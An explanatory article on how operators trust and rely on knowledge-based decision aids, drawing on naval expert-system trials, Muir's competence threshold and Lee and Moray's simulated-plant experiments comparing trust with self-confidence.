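# Operators' trust in knowledge-based decision support and its effect on team reliance

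## Knowledge-based decision support, trust and reliance

A knowledge-based system, also known as an expert system, is software that applies stored expert knowledge to data and offers a conclusion, often with an explanation. It counts as decision support when a person can accept or reject the conclusion before anyone acts on it. Researchers at Stanford University built some of the first such systems in the 1970s, including MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. Expert systems were the dominant form of applied artificial intelligence through the 1980s, according to IEEE's *Expert Systems*.

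Navies took an early interest in knowledge-based decision support because a warship receives more reports from its sensors and from other ships than a crew can easily sort by hand. Whether the software helps depends a good deal on the people using it. British naval research in the early 1990s considered the idea that each operator has a different level of competence that a system must reach before they will trust it. If so, half a crew could trust a system that the other half did not, and the crew would still have to give its commander a single account of what is around the ship.

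Here, the operator is the person who works with the system and reports or acts on its output. An aid is any system, knowledge-based or not, that recommends a judgement or action to a person who can accept or reject it.

### The parts of a knowledge-based system

A knowledge base stores the expert knowledge, most often as rules. Gadbois (1988), in *Alerting, Explanation, and Knowledge Acquisition for a Naval Threat Assessment Expert System*, defines a rule as having a left side that holds conditions and a right side that holds what to do once the data satisfy them. A second component, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts in memory, picks a rule whose conditions hold and executes it. The usual result is a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule, so a chain of small inferences can lead from a radar report to a judgement about a ship. Gadbois's program worked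 forward in this way, from data to conclusions. Other systems start from a hypothesis and look for facts that would support it.

The knowledge base also needs upkeep. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a separate program that experts could use to update MYCIN's rules.

The remaining component is the explanation facility. The software derives every conclusion from identifiable rules and facts, so it can record them and show them to the user. Gadbois wanted this partly to give users confidence in sound conclusions and partly to let them find the faults in unsound ones. These aims can conflict, since an explanation that persuades users does not necessarily expose mistakes.

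### An unidentified contact

STAMMER2 was an experimental program from the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego, built to make sense of contacts, which are things that a ship's sensors have picked up and somebody has to identify. *Evaluation of the Artificial Intelligence Program STAMMER2 in the Tactical Situation Assessment* (Ferranti, 1981) reproduces its rules. Each rule has a confidence between −1 and +1, which the rule's author chose. Positive values count for a conclusion and negative values against it.

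Suppose that radar picks up a vessel 10 nautical miles away, outside every merchant shipping lane. One rule counts against its being a merchant ship because it first appeared within 12 miles (−0.2), and another because it is outside the lanes (−0.08). After a second radar report, the rules about speed apply. The contact is making 27 knots, and any speed above 25 knots also counts against a merchant ship (−0.25). A marked change of course or speed between reports would be further evidence against a merchant ship. Under a separate rule, if a warship already on the plot could have reached the contact's position in the time available, that is evidence that the contact is a warship (+0.15).

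STAMMER2 pooled such evidence with formulas similar to MYCIN's, in which each new item closes a fraction of the remaining gap to certainty. On MYCIN's formula, the three items against a merchant give 1 − (0.8 × 0.92 × 0.75), or about 0.45, so three weak observations together make a fair case. When a conclusion needs several conditions to hold together, it can be no stronger than the weakest of them.

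A ship's receivers can also detect emissions from a distant transmitter and give its bearing, but not its distance. STAMMER2 logged such a report as a detection. At any stage, the operator could type WHY followed by a conclusion to see the rules behind it, or HOW to see which facts had let a particular rule apply.

Eight Navy and Air Force officers tried STAMMER2 in a simulated scenario and rated its usefulness 7.75 out of 10 on average. But they reasoned better than the program about emissions, because they could locate a transmitter from the point where bearing lines from different detections crossed, while STAMMER2 drew conclusions from each report separately. Ferranti found that the program had no rule for combining bearings, a gap that anyone with the printout could have identified, and thought it would be fairly simple to add one.

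### Aids that learn from examples

Navies can still buy rule-based software. According to its brochure, Systematic's *SitaWare Maritime* fuses radar tracks with ships' own position broadcasts and lets users define the rules for flagging suspicious behaviour.

Other military aids learn from data. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017, applied machine learning to drone video. In such work, engineers give the software many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the labels it produces mostly match the ones supplied. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can use a set of reports to draft an assessment or suggest a course of action. To an operator, these aids look much like STAMMER2. They take in data and produce a conclusion, and someone has to decide whether to believe it.

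A trained network is harder to inspect than a knowledge-based system. No line in it corresponds to "faster than 25 knots, so probably not a merchant". Researchers can recover parts of what such networks compute, but an officer on watch cannot do it by typing WHY. Trained networks are also harder to repair. Ferranti's missing rule would have taken a few lines of code, whereas correcting a trained model often means more training and then new tests to find out what else has changed.

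A language model can supply an explanation on request, probably a more readable one than STAMMER2's. In 1988, Gadbois distinguished explanations that follow the path the program actually took from those that present another line of reasoning that would have led to the same conclusion. Gadbois considered the second kind useful where the true path was too complex to mean much to a typical user. An operator using a language model, however, generally has no way to tell which kind is on the screen.

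Operators may be unable to see how a knowledge-based system reaches its conclusions, even when engineers can inspect its rules. In June 1992 and February 1993, A. Simpson and G. N. Brander studied operators of the Data Fusion Technology Demonstrator System, a British knowledge-based prototype that combined sensor reports at sea. In their account, which Taylor and Reising (1995) published in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, one operator remarked that he could not see the weights the system gave to different pieces of evidence.

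### The command setting

In a warship's operations room, several operators work at once on the tactical picture, a shared display of contacts, each with a position, a course and, if possible, an identity. On American ships the picture goes to the Tactical Action Officer, whom Ferranti describes as a trusted subordinate with authority to release weapons when the captain is temporarily absent. This officer sees the ship's own sensor reports and also receives messages from outside, either whole or in summary. When those messages concern things well beyond the range of the ship's sensors, the officer has to work out whether two reports describe one vessel or two.

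Nobody can recheck all the information. Ferranti pointed to the time lost in re-evaluating information that someone has already screened, and suggested that a heavy flow of data might force a ship to delegate separate areas to separate people. The chief decision-maker would then command by negation, so subordinates would act and the commander would step in only to stop them. A label that looked plausible would therefore be accepted if the commander said nothing.

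Most early research on explanation concerned medical diagnosis, and Simpson and Brander identify the real-time pace of naval work as the critical difference. Operating near land can make this work harder. Hutchins, writing on the errors experienced naval officers make there, describes crowded water and airspace where friendly, neutral and hostile craft mix, which can make identification "profoundly difficult". Even so, the risk to neutral ships and aircraft must stay very low.

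The picture also loses detail before it reaches the commander. The British prototype constructed several hypotheses about a contact but displayed only the best. A single letter in the contact's label could mark an ambiguity, and a separate explanation window showed the scores behind an identity. So a commander who reads "aircraft" on the display may not know how close the second-best hypothesis came. The word also doesn't show whether an operator examined the label.

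Simpson and Brander note that an operator already has to trust the people above and below them in the chain of command for information. A decision aid adds another source to that chain, and some of the people passing along its conclusions will trust it more than others do.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on the aid's output. An operator forms beliefs about an aid from information and experience, and these beliefs shape trust, which inclines the operator to use the aid or not. Whether the operator then uses it also depends on factors such as workload, the time available and the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided.

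Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the resulting state of vulnerability. Lee and See object that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of everything else that governs behaviour. For example, if using the aid were the same as trusting it, an operator who ignored it because she was busy would count as distrusting it, and the designers would try to correct a distrust that did not exist.

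The standard example of trust without reliance is an operator who thinks well of the decision aid and intends to consult it, but has no time to call up its assessment. A contact is closing fast, so she identifies it herself.

Operators rely on an aid they do not trust when they have no better option. An operator with forty contacts on the display, and no other source of labels for most of them, may pass on the aid's labels even though he thinks poorly of them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) write that people may also have to rely on present-day AI systems that they do not much trust. After the second British trial, 60% of the operators told Simpson and Brander that they would sometimes accept a hypothesis even if they disagreed with the reasoning behind it. These operators may still have trusted the system, since a person can reject one line of reasoning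 and think well of the system overall. But their answers suggest that a log of accepted labels is a poor guide to what the operators thought of the labels.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following an aid when it is wrong, or when the operator would do better alone. Underreliance is rejecting an aid when it is right, or better than the operator. Much of the literature calls these automation bias and algorithm aversion, while Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their discussion of disuse cites paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits.

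Operators complained that the British prototype labelled surface ships moving at 25 knots as aircraft. Accepting that label would be overreliance. If the contact had really been a slow helicopter, an operator who changed the label to "ship" would have been underrelying.

A count of correct decisions can hide both overreliance and underreliance. Suppose an aid labels 90 of 100 contacts correctly. One operator accepts every label and gets 90 right. Another corrects six of the ten errors but overrules six correct labels, and gets 90 right too. The first overrelied ten times, while the second overrelied four times and underrelied six times. Only the second showed some ability to spot a bad label. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experimental studies, reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. They also report recent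 evidence that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on an aid appropriately. Good calibration, meaning a close match between a person's trust and what the aid can do, must therefore be visible in individual decisions as well as in questionnaire answers.

Overreliance takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when the operator accepts the label "aircraft" for a patrol boat and the air-defence team turns its attention to it. An error of omission is failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* mostly made errors of omission.

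Gadbois's program shows how an omission could occur in a command setting. A user could define an alert, for instance for two craft of the same category within range to intercept and due to pass within 200 nautical miles, and the program displayed a warning when every condition held. But the conditions could refer only to objects that the system was tracking, and Gadbois acknowledged that some relevant threats do not involve tracks. Such a threat would not trigger a warning, and an operator in the habit of waiting for warnings would have no cue to look for it.

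Omissions are also harder for anyone else to catch than wrong labels, which appear on the display, where a colleague may challenge them and call up the rules behind them. When a warning never appears, there is nothing to query. Gadbois listed finding out why an alert had not gone off as one of the program's limitations.

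## The competence threshold and the naval trials behind it

Bonnie Muir, a researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed that each operator has a personal standard for trusting a machine. In a 1987 paper on the design of decision aids, Muir applied accounts of trust between people to trust in machines. Simpson and Brander used the idea a few years later in their trials of the British data fusion prototype.

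### Muir's model

Muir drew on two earlier theories, which Lee (2020) describes in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. In one of them, published in 1983, the sociologist Bernard Barber wrote that trust consists of three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently (as a patient expects of a surgeon), and that anyone with a duty towards us will put it before their own interests, which Barber called fiduciary responsibility. Muir kept all three for machines. Competence applies to machines fairly easily, but responsibility is harder to apply because a pump or a program has no interests to set aside. In the questionnaire Muir later used, "responsibility" meant something closer to doing the job the machine was designed for.

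Muir also adopted the engineer Jens Rasmussen's three levels of competence: practised skill, the use of known rules, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule applies. An aid can do well at one level and badly at another. STAMMER2 could apply its rules about speed and shipping lanes, but it had no other method to use when an officer would have crossed two bearing lines.

To explain how trust grows, Muir drew on research into close relationships by the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues. In their account, people first learn to predict what a partner does, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith that the partner will behave well in new situations. Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in the same order. An operator would first notice that an aid repeatedly labels fast movers correctly, would later count on its labels in general, and might eventually trust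 it in a kind of engagement where it had never been tried.

According to Simpson and Brander, Muir held that competent performance does the most to build trust, and that each person has a "criterion of competence", or competence threshold, below which they will judge a system untrustworthy. Muir also thought that people tend to mistrust knowledge-based systems at first because relying on one carries a risk, whereas people usually start out trusting one another. On that view, a new aid starts below the operator's threshold and has to perform well before the operator's opinion of it changes.

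Under the proposal, an operator trusts the aid when the competence they see in it, *c*, is at least as large as the competence they require, *t*. Suppose that four operators all judge an aid to be right about 85% of contacts, and that they require 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The first two trust it. If engineers improve the aid until everyone judges it right 96% of the time, all four trust it, and if a faulty radar lowers the figure to 60%, none do. The operators disagree only when the competence they see in the aid is between the lowest threshold and the highest.

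But *c* also varies between operators. Two people with the same threshold may disagree about an aid because only one of them has seen it fail. Disagreement within a crew therefore does not necessarily mean that its members have different thresholds, which makes the naval results hard to interpret.

### An argument for designing around individuals

Simpson and Brander noted that the criterion of competence, and so trust, might vary between operators. They thought this had important implications for naval command systems but did not state them. The argument below is a reconstruction, and neither they nor Muir put it in this form.

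1. An operator trusts an aid if they find it competent enough, and not otherwise.
2. How much competence is enough depends on the operator.
3. The members of a crew differ in how much they require.
4. So a crew will rely unevenly on one and the same aid.
5. Uneven reliance harms the work of the team.
6. So designers must provide for individual operators, and not only for an average one.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate claims, because thresholds could vary widely among people in general but be similar among crew members selected and trained by one navy. Step 4 also assumes, though the list doesn't say so, that operators mostly use what they trust and avoid what they don't. This assumption can fail, as it does for the operator with forty contacts and no other source of labels.

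The later steps of the argument matter little if steps 1 and 2 are false. Muir and Neville Moray tested a claim close to step 1 in the laboratory.

### The pasteurizer experiments

The experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) used a simulated milk pasteurization plant. A pump draws raw milk from a vat and sends it through a heater. In the version that Lee later reprogrammed, milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized. Cooler milk recirculates, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator sets the heater by hand, but can run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The aim is to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

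The experimenters then introduced faults into the pump. Its response to commands and the display of its rate could each be exact, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by an amount that kept changing, which made nine versions of the plant. Six male engineering students each ran every version four times and filled in questionnaires on how far they trusted the pump and how competent, predictable and dependable they found it.

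Trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to that component's other functions, but not to independent components. If naval operators react the same way, a crew that has seen a few patrol boats labelled as aircraft might also doubt the system's assessments of hostility, even if those are accurate.

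The type of error mattered as well as its size. Simpson and Brander cite a 1987 paper in which Muir and Moray found that a small variable error reduced trust as much as a large constant one. In the 1996 results, as Lee tabulates them, the variable error reduced trust more than the constant one. Lee's own version of the plant had a constant error of 10% and a variable error with a standard deviation of 2%. Suppose the operator asks for 20 litres a second. The pump with the constant error delivers 22 every time, and an operator who notices this can ask for about 18.2 and get the right flow. The pump with the variable error delivers between 19.2 and 20.8 about 95% of the time. Its flow is practically always closer to the target, but the operator cannot correct its error.

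So operators judge an aid's competence by how predictable its errors are, as well as by how often it makes them. If an aid labels every surface ship above a certain speed as an aircraft, a crew can learn the pattern. An aid that makes half as many errors, but at random, might well be harder to trust.

### Replications in Japan

Lee repeated the experiment with two groups of twelve Japanese students, and some of the results differed from the originals. Muir and Moray had found, contrary to Muir's prediction, that faith best predicted overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. In Lee's groups, dependability was the best predictor at almost every stage. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, describe the earlier attempt as a failure to replicate. However, the argument about thresholds does not depend on the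 order in which trust develops.

Lee's results on competence are more relevant. In the first group, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine versions of the plant, and it usually did so in the second group too. This does not undermine step 1, which doesn't need a sharp distinction between the two. To rate competence, operators judged whether the pump performed its function properly and produced the flow they requested. To rate responsibility, they judged whether it performed the task it was designed for and maintained the volume in the system. Anyone who thinks the pump works well will rate it highly on both, and in the first group the two ratings had a correlation of 0.79.

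The second group's results give a better reason for caution, because the fault that most reduced their production score was not the one that most reduced their trust. A constant error in the pump's response cut the score from about 90 to 84 but did not significantly reduce their trust in the pump. A variable error in the display had no significant effect on the score, but it reduced trust in the display from about 75 to 60 out of 100.

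Taylor, Shadrake and Haugh found a similar gap in a simulation of aircraft automation, reported in the same volume as the naval trials (Taylor and Reising). The automation sometimes failed to help at the right time or in the right way, and participants compensated without noticing the failures. Their trust ratings were related to how competent they thought the automation was, but not to the failures. Step 1 is therefore a claim about perceived competence, and an operator can be wrong about whether an aid has reached their threshold.

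It is also not obvious that a threshold exists. In the pasteurizer studies, the more competent people thought the pump was, the more they trusted it, which is what one would see if trust rose smoothly with no cut-off. A cut-off might still appear when people have to make a yes-or-no decision. Lee's second group had to say yes or no when asked whether they trusted the pump, and they said yes in 75 of the 90 cases that Lee analysed. The pump had no fault in only ten of the 90 cases, so at least 65 of the yes answers were for a faulty pump. This fits the idea that people have a standard short of perfection, although some participants may have missed the faults.

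### Do people differ?

The replications provide some indirect evidence on step 2. In the second group, the average trust rating ranged from 71 for the worst-rated version of the plant to 87 for the best. The standard deviation among the ten people rating each version was between 10 and 21 points. Ratings seem to have depended about as much on the rater as on the pump. But people use rating scales differently, so a 70 from a cautious person may express as much trust as an 85 from someone else.

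Behaviour is easier to compare than ratings. Of the nine people whose data Lee kept from the first group, three ran the pump by hand throughout and another three left it on automatic throughout. These six may have chosen for reasons that had little to do with the pump's competence, such as how well they thought they could run it themselves. That seems at least as likely as a difference in thresholds, which would mean that even a faultless pump did not meet three people's standards and that the worst pump easily met the other three's.

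The replications also give little support to the assumption behind step 4. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust in the automation and use of it. Lee found a correlation of 0.31 between trust and time spent in automatic mode in the first group, and only 0.09 in the second, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. The original students left the pump on automatic only 12% of the time, compared with 64% and 27% in Lee's groups, so the three groups approached the automation quite differently.

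### The prototype at sea

By 1990, the Admiralty Research Establishment at Portsdown, in the south of England, had a programme to demonstrate knowledge-based data fusion for naval command, including sea trials. In *SANDERLING Final Report*, Jenkins and Kennedy (1990) planned further research to build on this programme. They divided naval command into data fusion, situation assessment, resource allocation and planning. The demonstration system dealt with data fusion, and was probably the system Simpson and Brander studied, or its forerunner.

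The system in the 1992 and 1993 trials gave each contact a standard identity (how hostile it was) and a platform identity (what type of craft it was). Operators could overrule either. They could also tell the system that two reports concerned the same vessel, or that it had wrongly merged reports of two vessels.

Simpson and Brander collected questionnaires, semi-structured interviews, video recordings and system logs. They did not set the operators any tasks because they wanted to see what people would use the technology for. The most important data came from the second trial. It was the longest exercise in which anyone had used the system, and the operators had more experience with it by then.

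After each trial the operators answered questions about the system, which the table paraphrases.

| Question | June 1992 | February 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you trust the system? | Yes 50%, no 25%, unsure 25% | Yes 40%, no 20%, unsure 40% |
| Do you know how accurate it is? | Yes 50%, no 50% | Yes 90%, no 10% |
| Is it predictable? | Most of the time 25%, unsure 75% | Not always 20%, unsure 80% |
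| How often do you use its explanations? | Often 75%, not very often 25% | Very often 40%, often 50%, not very often 10% |

In both trials more operators trusted the system than distrusted it, which is unexpected if people start out mistrusting knowledge-based systems. Simpson and Brander point out that earlier research on supervisory control had found a bias towards distrust, especially among novices. They suggest that their operators differed because they were new to the system but not to the job.

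The answers on accuracy fit a simple threshold least well. By February nearly everyone thought they knew how accurate the system was, but more people than before were unsure whether they trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% thought they knew its accuracy and still could not say whether they trusted it. Someone who compares an aid's accuracy with a personal standard should be able to say, unless the accuracy happens to match that standard exactly.

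Simpson and Brander's explanation is that the operators had learned how often the system was wrong but not when it would be wrong. The system did not always reach the same hypothesis from the same data, so the operators' uncertainty was reasonable. This agrees with the pasteurizer results, where an error that operators could not anticipate reduced trust more than its size would suggest. If there is a threshold, operators' judgment of whether the aid meets it probably depends partly on knowing where the aid fails. For example, an operator might find the system good enough for merchant ships in open water but not know how far to trust its labels close to shore.

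### How few operators answered

All of these percentages need careful handling because they seem to come from very few operators. Simpson and Brander never give the number, but every June figure is a multiple of 25%, which is what four respondents would produce. Nearly all the February figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten respondents. The one exception is the 38% who wanted information that the explanations lacked, which would fit three people out of eight.

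Trust in the system fell from two of four operators in June to four of ten in February, but one more yes in February would have left the percentage unchanged. The rise in the share who thought they knew the system's accuracy, from two of four to nine of ten, looks more solid, though if the eleven yeses had fallen at random among the fourteen people, the June group would have received two or fewer about 18% of the time. The crew also changed, so it is unclear how many people answered both times, and the table may not show how any one operator's trust changed.

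### What the logs recorded

The logs from the second trial provide a check on the questionnaires. They contain 818 attempts to change a contact's standard identity and 648 to change its platform identity. Simpson and Brander treat these attempts mainly as disagreements with the system, and the attempts show that the operators did not accept its labels blindly.

These manual changes are weak evidence about trust, though. The paper does not report how many labels the operators left alone, so readers cannot calculate the share they rejected. It also does not report how many of the changes were correct. Some operators had information that the system lacked, such as a visual sighting or a voice report from the officer of the watch, so they could correct a label and still think highly of the software. Operators also sometimes merged contacts by hand just to tidy the display.

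In the questionnaires, every operator said they would change one of the system's hypotheses, but generally only if they were very certain it was wrong. Most could not say what would make them certain, beyond a gut feeling. Simpson and Brander attributed this to people's reliance on context. Some operators said they judged a label by how the situation had built up and how similar situations had gone in the past. The system used fixed weights, whereas operators could adjust theirs to the circumstances.

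In February, 90% of operators said that they used the explanations often or very often, but the logs and videos show that they rarely opened them. Nobody opened the window with the scores behind an identity during the recorded periods. There were practical reasons for this. The designers had intended the explanations mainly for developers and commanders, operators complained about how long it took to reach the lower levels, and there was often no time to look. This matters for the threshold because the figures on trust come from the same questionnaires. Operators who misjudged how often they opened the explanations may also have misreported their trust, which the logs cannot verify.

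### Whether the trials found a threshold

Simpson and Brander conclude that accuracy and predictability were the most important influences on trust, and that a system must satisfy the operator's criterion of competence. Their data do not establish either claim. In interviews, the operators named several things that affected their trust, including their prior expectations and the system's reasoning, accuracy, predictability and explanations. None of these was related to whether they said they trusted the system. With perhaps ten respondents, the study could easily have missed a real relation, so this is not much evidence against Muir. The conclusions therefore rest on what the operators said mattered to them and on Muir's theory.

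The trials did not measure anyone's threshold, either. All the operators used one system, and Simpson and Brander could not control how well it performed for each of them. Training differed between operators, and poor sensors sometimes spoiled the system's data. An operator who distrusted the system may have had a strict standard, or may have used it when the sensors were performing badly. The trials therefore cannot separate differences in *t* from differences in *c*.

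The best support for step 2 comes from the interviews. Some operators said they had been taught not to trust a computer, but that an explanation would let them see whether they agreed with it. Another saw no reason to question this system when he already accepted other systems' output. These operators could easily judge identical performance differently. A third said he trusted the system as long as he knew why it was wrong, which hardly seems to require any particular level of competence.

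One operator raised a different difficulty. He said that whether he would accept a hypothesis whose reasoning he disagreed with would depend strongly on the tactical situation and the consequences of a mistake. He might, for example, accept a doubtful label on a distant merchant ship but refuse an equally doubtful one on an aircraft heading for his own ship. If most operators are like this, one person's threshold could vary more during a watch than thresholds vary across the crew, and adjusting the aid to each individual would miss the larger source of variation.

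Simpson and Brander recommended studying trust in a controlled setting, and the pasteurizer shows roughly what that would involve. Each operator would use several versions of the aid whose error rates the researchers had set. After each one, the operator would estimate how often it had been wrong and say whether they trusted it. The estimate gives *c*, and the point at which the answers change from no to yes gives *t*. To find out whether the threshold depends on the person or the situation, the researchers would have to repeat the procedure with the same operators and higher stakes.

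## Trust weighed against self-confidence

An operator can also decide whether to use an aid by asking whether it is likely to do better than she would, without needing a personal standard of the kind Muir proposed. A system that labels 85% of contacts correctly would be worth following for a trainee but a nuisance for the most skilled operator on the ship. John D. Lee and Neville Moray found evidence for this kind of comparison in the early 1990s, using another simulated pasteurization plant.

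### Lee and Moray's experiments

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators controlled a plant with three automatic controllers. They could leave each controller on or do its job by hand. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually, and Lee compared these ratings with their use of automatic and manual control. This is the Lee who later wrote with See, not the one who repeated Muir's work in Japan.

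The first experiment introduced transient and continuous faults, which affected trust over several trials. According to Lee and See, trust falls after a temporary failure and then recovers, whereas a permanent fault lowers trust until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. But trust in a pump controller did not fully recover when the controller became more reliable.

Trust was a poor predictor of automation use in the results Lee and Moray published in 1992. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists three correlations between trust and use from those results, all slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23). With 18 participants, none is distinguishable from zero, though a strong positive correlation would probably have shown up.

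Lee's second experiment combined trust with self-confidence in a time-series model, which predicts each trial partly from the ones before it. Leaving out the random terms, it had roughly this form:

use of automation = *a* × (previous use) + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

The full model accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. These high figures don't show how much the comparison of trust with self-confidence contributed, because previous use is also one of the inputs. With that input, the model would accurately predict the behavior of someone who never touched the switch, whatever they thought of the automation.

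The third experiment used different faults, and the same kind of model still described what operators did. Operators' personal biases also matched their general attitudes towards automation. Two people with the same trust in this plant's controllers and the same self-confidence could therefore behave differently. The bias is the closest thing in these results to Muir's personal criterion.

Some of the differences between participants may have started small. Lee and See describe how a slight difference in initial trust could lead one person to switch the automation on and another to work by hand. The first person then sees the automation perform well and trusts it more, while the second learns little about it. After an hour, their levels of trust could differ widely.

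### Slow to switch

In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that very few operators switched to automatic control when a disturbance affected their ability to control the simulated plant manually. Most carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the plant. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual. Turning on the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching does not explain their reluctance.

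This is hard to explain as a simple comparison of trust with self-confidence. Either the operators stayed confident in themselves despite the evidence, or they were not continually comparing themselves with the automation.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, partly explain reliance by comparing operators' trust in automation with their self-confidence. At each step in their model, trust moves part of the way towards the operator's current view of the automation's competence, and self-confidence moves in the same way towards the operator's view of their own. The operator's preference is trust minus self-confidence. They switch to manual control when it falls below −θ and back to automatic when it rises above θ. This margin prevents constant switching. Gao and Lee set trust to move half of the remaining distance at each step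 and set θ at 0.27.

Suppose an operator starts with trust of 0.9 and steady self-confidence of 0.6, and the automation's competence drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Ignoring random variation, trust falls to 0.55, then 0.375, then about 0.29. The operator keeps relying on the faulty automation until the third step, when trust minus self-confidence falls below −0.27. If an engineer then restores the automation's competence to 0.9, and the operator can see this, trust takes five steps to rise enough for the operator to switch back. But if running the plant by hand has meanwhile raised their self-confidence to 0.65, trust can never exceed it by more than 0.25, so they stay with manual control although the automation is better.

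In practice, operators may not see the aid improve. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe only while using it, such as a pump controller, from automation whose output stays visible. An air traffic controller can see how the radar is working even when not accepting what it shows. A decision aid that labels contacts is like the radar, so trust in it should recover faster. However, operators cannot tell from a label alone whether it is correct, and at sea they may find out late or never.

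Gao and Lee compared their model with data from an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant, with faults in automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how people divided their time between automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these data, so the result shows that the model can describe such behaviour. Predicting new behaviour would be a stronger test.

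### The two rules

Let *c* be the competence an operator sees in the aid and *t* the competence they require, as before. Let *m* be the competence they see in themselves when working unaided.

- **Threshold rule:** rely on the aid if *c* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a constant for that operator.
- **Comparison rule:** rely on the aid if *c* > *m*.

All three quantities are subjective, so under the comparison rule an operator can misjudge themselves as well as the aid.

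The two rules differ in practice because *m* can change from one task to the next. An operator may be good at identifying merchant ships in open water but poor at identifying small craft near a harbour. Under the comparison rule, she should use the same aid more near the harbour if it performs better there than she does. Under the threshold rule, her use of the aid would change only if its apparent competence changed.

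If *m* stays the same, though, the rules are indistinguishable, because someone who always believes they are right about 80% of the time will behave as if they had a threshold of 80%. So crew members who seem to have different standards for an aid may instead differ in how good they think they are at the job. This would change the remedy, since a commander could help correct a mistaken self-assessment but might have to work around a fixed personal standard.

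### Three operators and one aid

Suppose an aid labels 85% of contacts correctly, and three operators know this. Working alone, they label 60%, 80% and 95% correctly. Any operator who relies on the aid accepts all its labels, and so is right 85% of the time.

| Unaided accuracy | Threshold rule, *t* = 80% | Comparison rule, accurate self-assessment | Comparison rule, weakest operator believes they are right 90% of the time |
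| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 85% | 85% | 60% |
| 80% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Average | 85% | 88.3% | 80% |

With a threshold of 80%, all three rely on the aid. This helps the first two, but the best operator loses 10 points. The comparison rule avoids that loss and gives the best average, as long as everyone knows how good they are. If the weakest operator thinks they are right 90% of the time, they refuse the aid and lose 25 points. The average is then lower than under the threshold rule.

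Overconfidence does no harm here until operators believe they are more accurate than the aid. The weakest operator could believe they were right 84% of the time, an overestimate of 24 points, and still correctly choose to use the aid. At 86%, they would refuse it. The middle operator could also wrongly refuse the aid but would lose only 5 points of accuracy, because the aid was not much better than they were.

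Real operators don't have to accept every label. The best operator might exceed 95% accuracy by consulting the aid only about contacts she found difficult, especially if its errors fell on different contacts from hers. Comparing her overall accuracy with the aid's would not show her where their errors differ.

### When some mistakes cost more

Every mistake counts equally towards accuracy, but a miss (treating a hostile contact as harmless) may do far more harm than a false alarm (treating a harmless contact as hostile). A false alarm can also be the worse mistake if it might lead a ship to fire on an airliner.

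In a hypothetical set of 100 contacts, ten are hostile. An aid that misses 5% of hostile contacts and raises false alarms on 20% of harmless ones averages 0.5 misses and 18 false alarms, so it is right 81.5% of the time. An operator who misses 15% and raises false alarms on 5% averages 1.5 misses and 4.5 false alarms, so she is right 94% of the time. On accuracy alone she should ignore the aid, but relying on it would prevent one miss and add 13.5 false alarms on average. She should therefore follow it if a miss is more than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

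In general, if a fraction *h* of contacts is hostile, relying on the aid is better when

*h* × (cost of a miss) × (operator's miss rate − aid's miss rate) > (1 − *h*) × (cost of a false alarm) × (aid's false-alarm rate − operator's false-alarm rate).

Potential gains and losses also affect how sure an operator needs to be that the aid is working. Gao and Lee give an example in which a fault affects either the automation or manual control. If the automation is faulty, using it loses 500 points and manual control gains 200. If the fault affects manual control, using the automation gains 500 points and manual control loses 200. If *p* is the probability that the automation is faulty, using it is worth 500 − 1,000*p* on average and manual control is worth 400*p* − 200. These are equal when *p* is one half, so the operator should use the automation if it is more likely than not to be working.

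Now suppose that using faulty automation loses 1,500 points, with the automation, the operator's skill and everything else unchanged. The break-even point falls to 700/2,400, or about 29%, so the operator should be at least 71% sure that the automation is sound before using it. On this account, the operator in the British trials who said he would judge a doubtful hypothesis by the consequences of a mistake was reasonable, and his personal standard need not have been unstable.

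### Misjudging one's own ability

The comparison rule works well only if people have a fair idea of their own competence, and often they don't. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation was based on each person's own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. People still had more confidence in themselves. Since performance was equal, the preference must have come from how they judged themselves or the automation.

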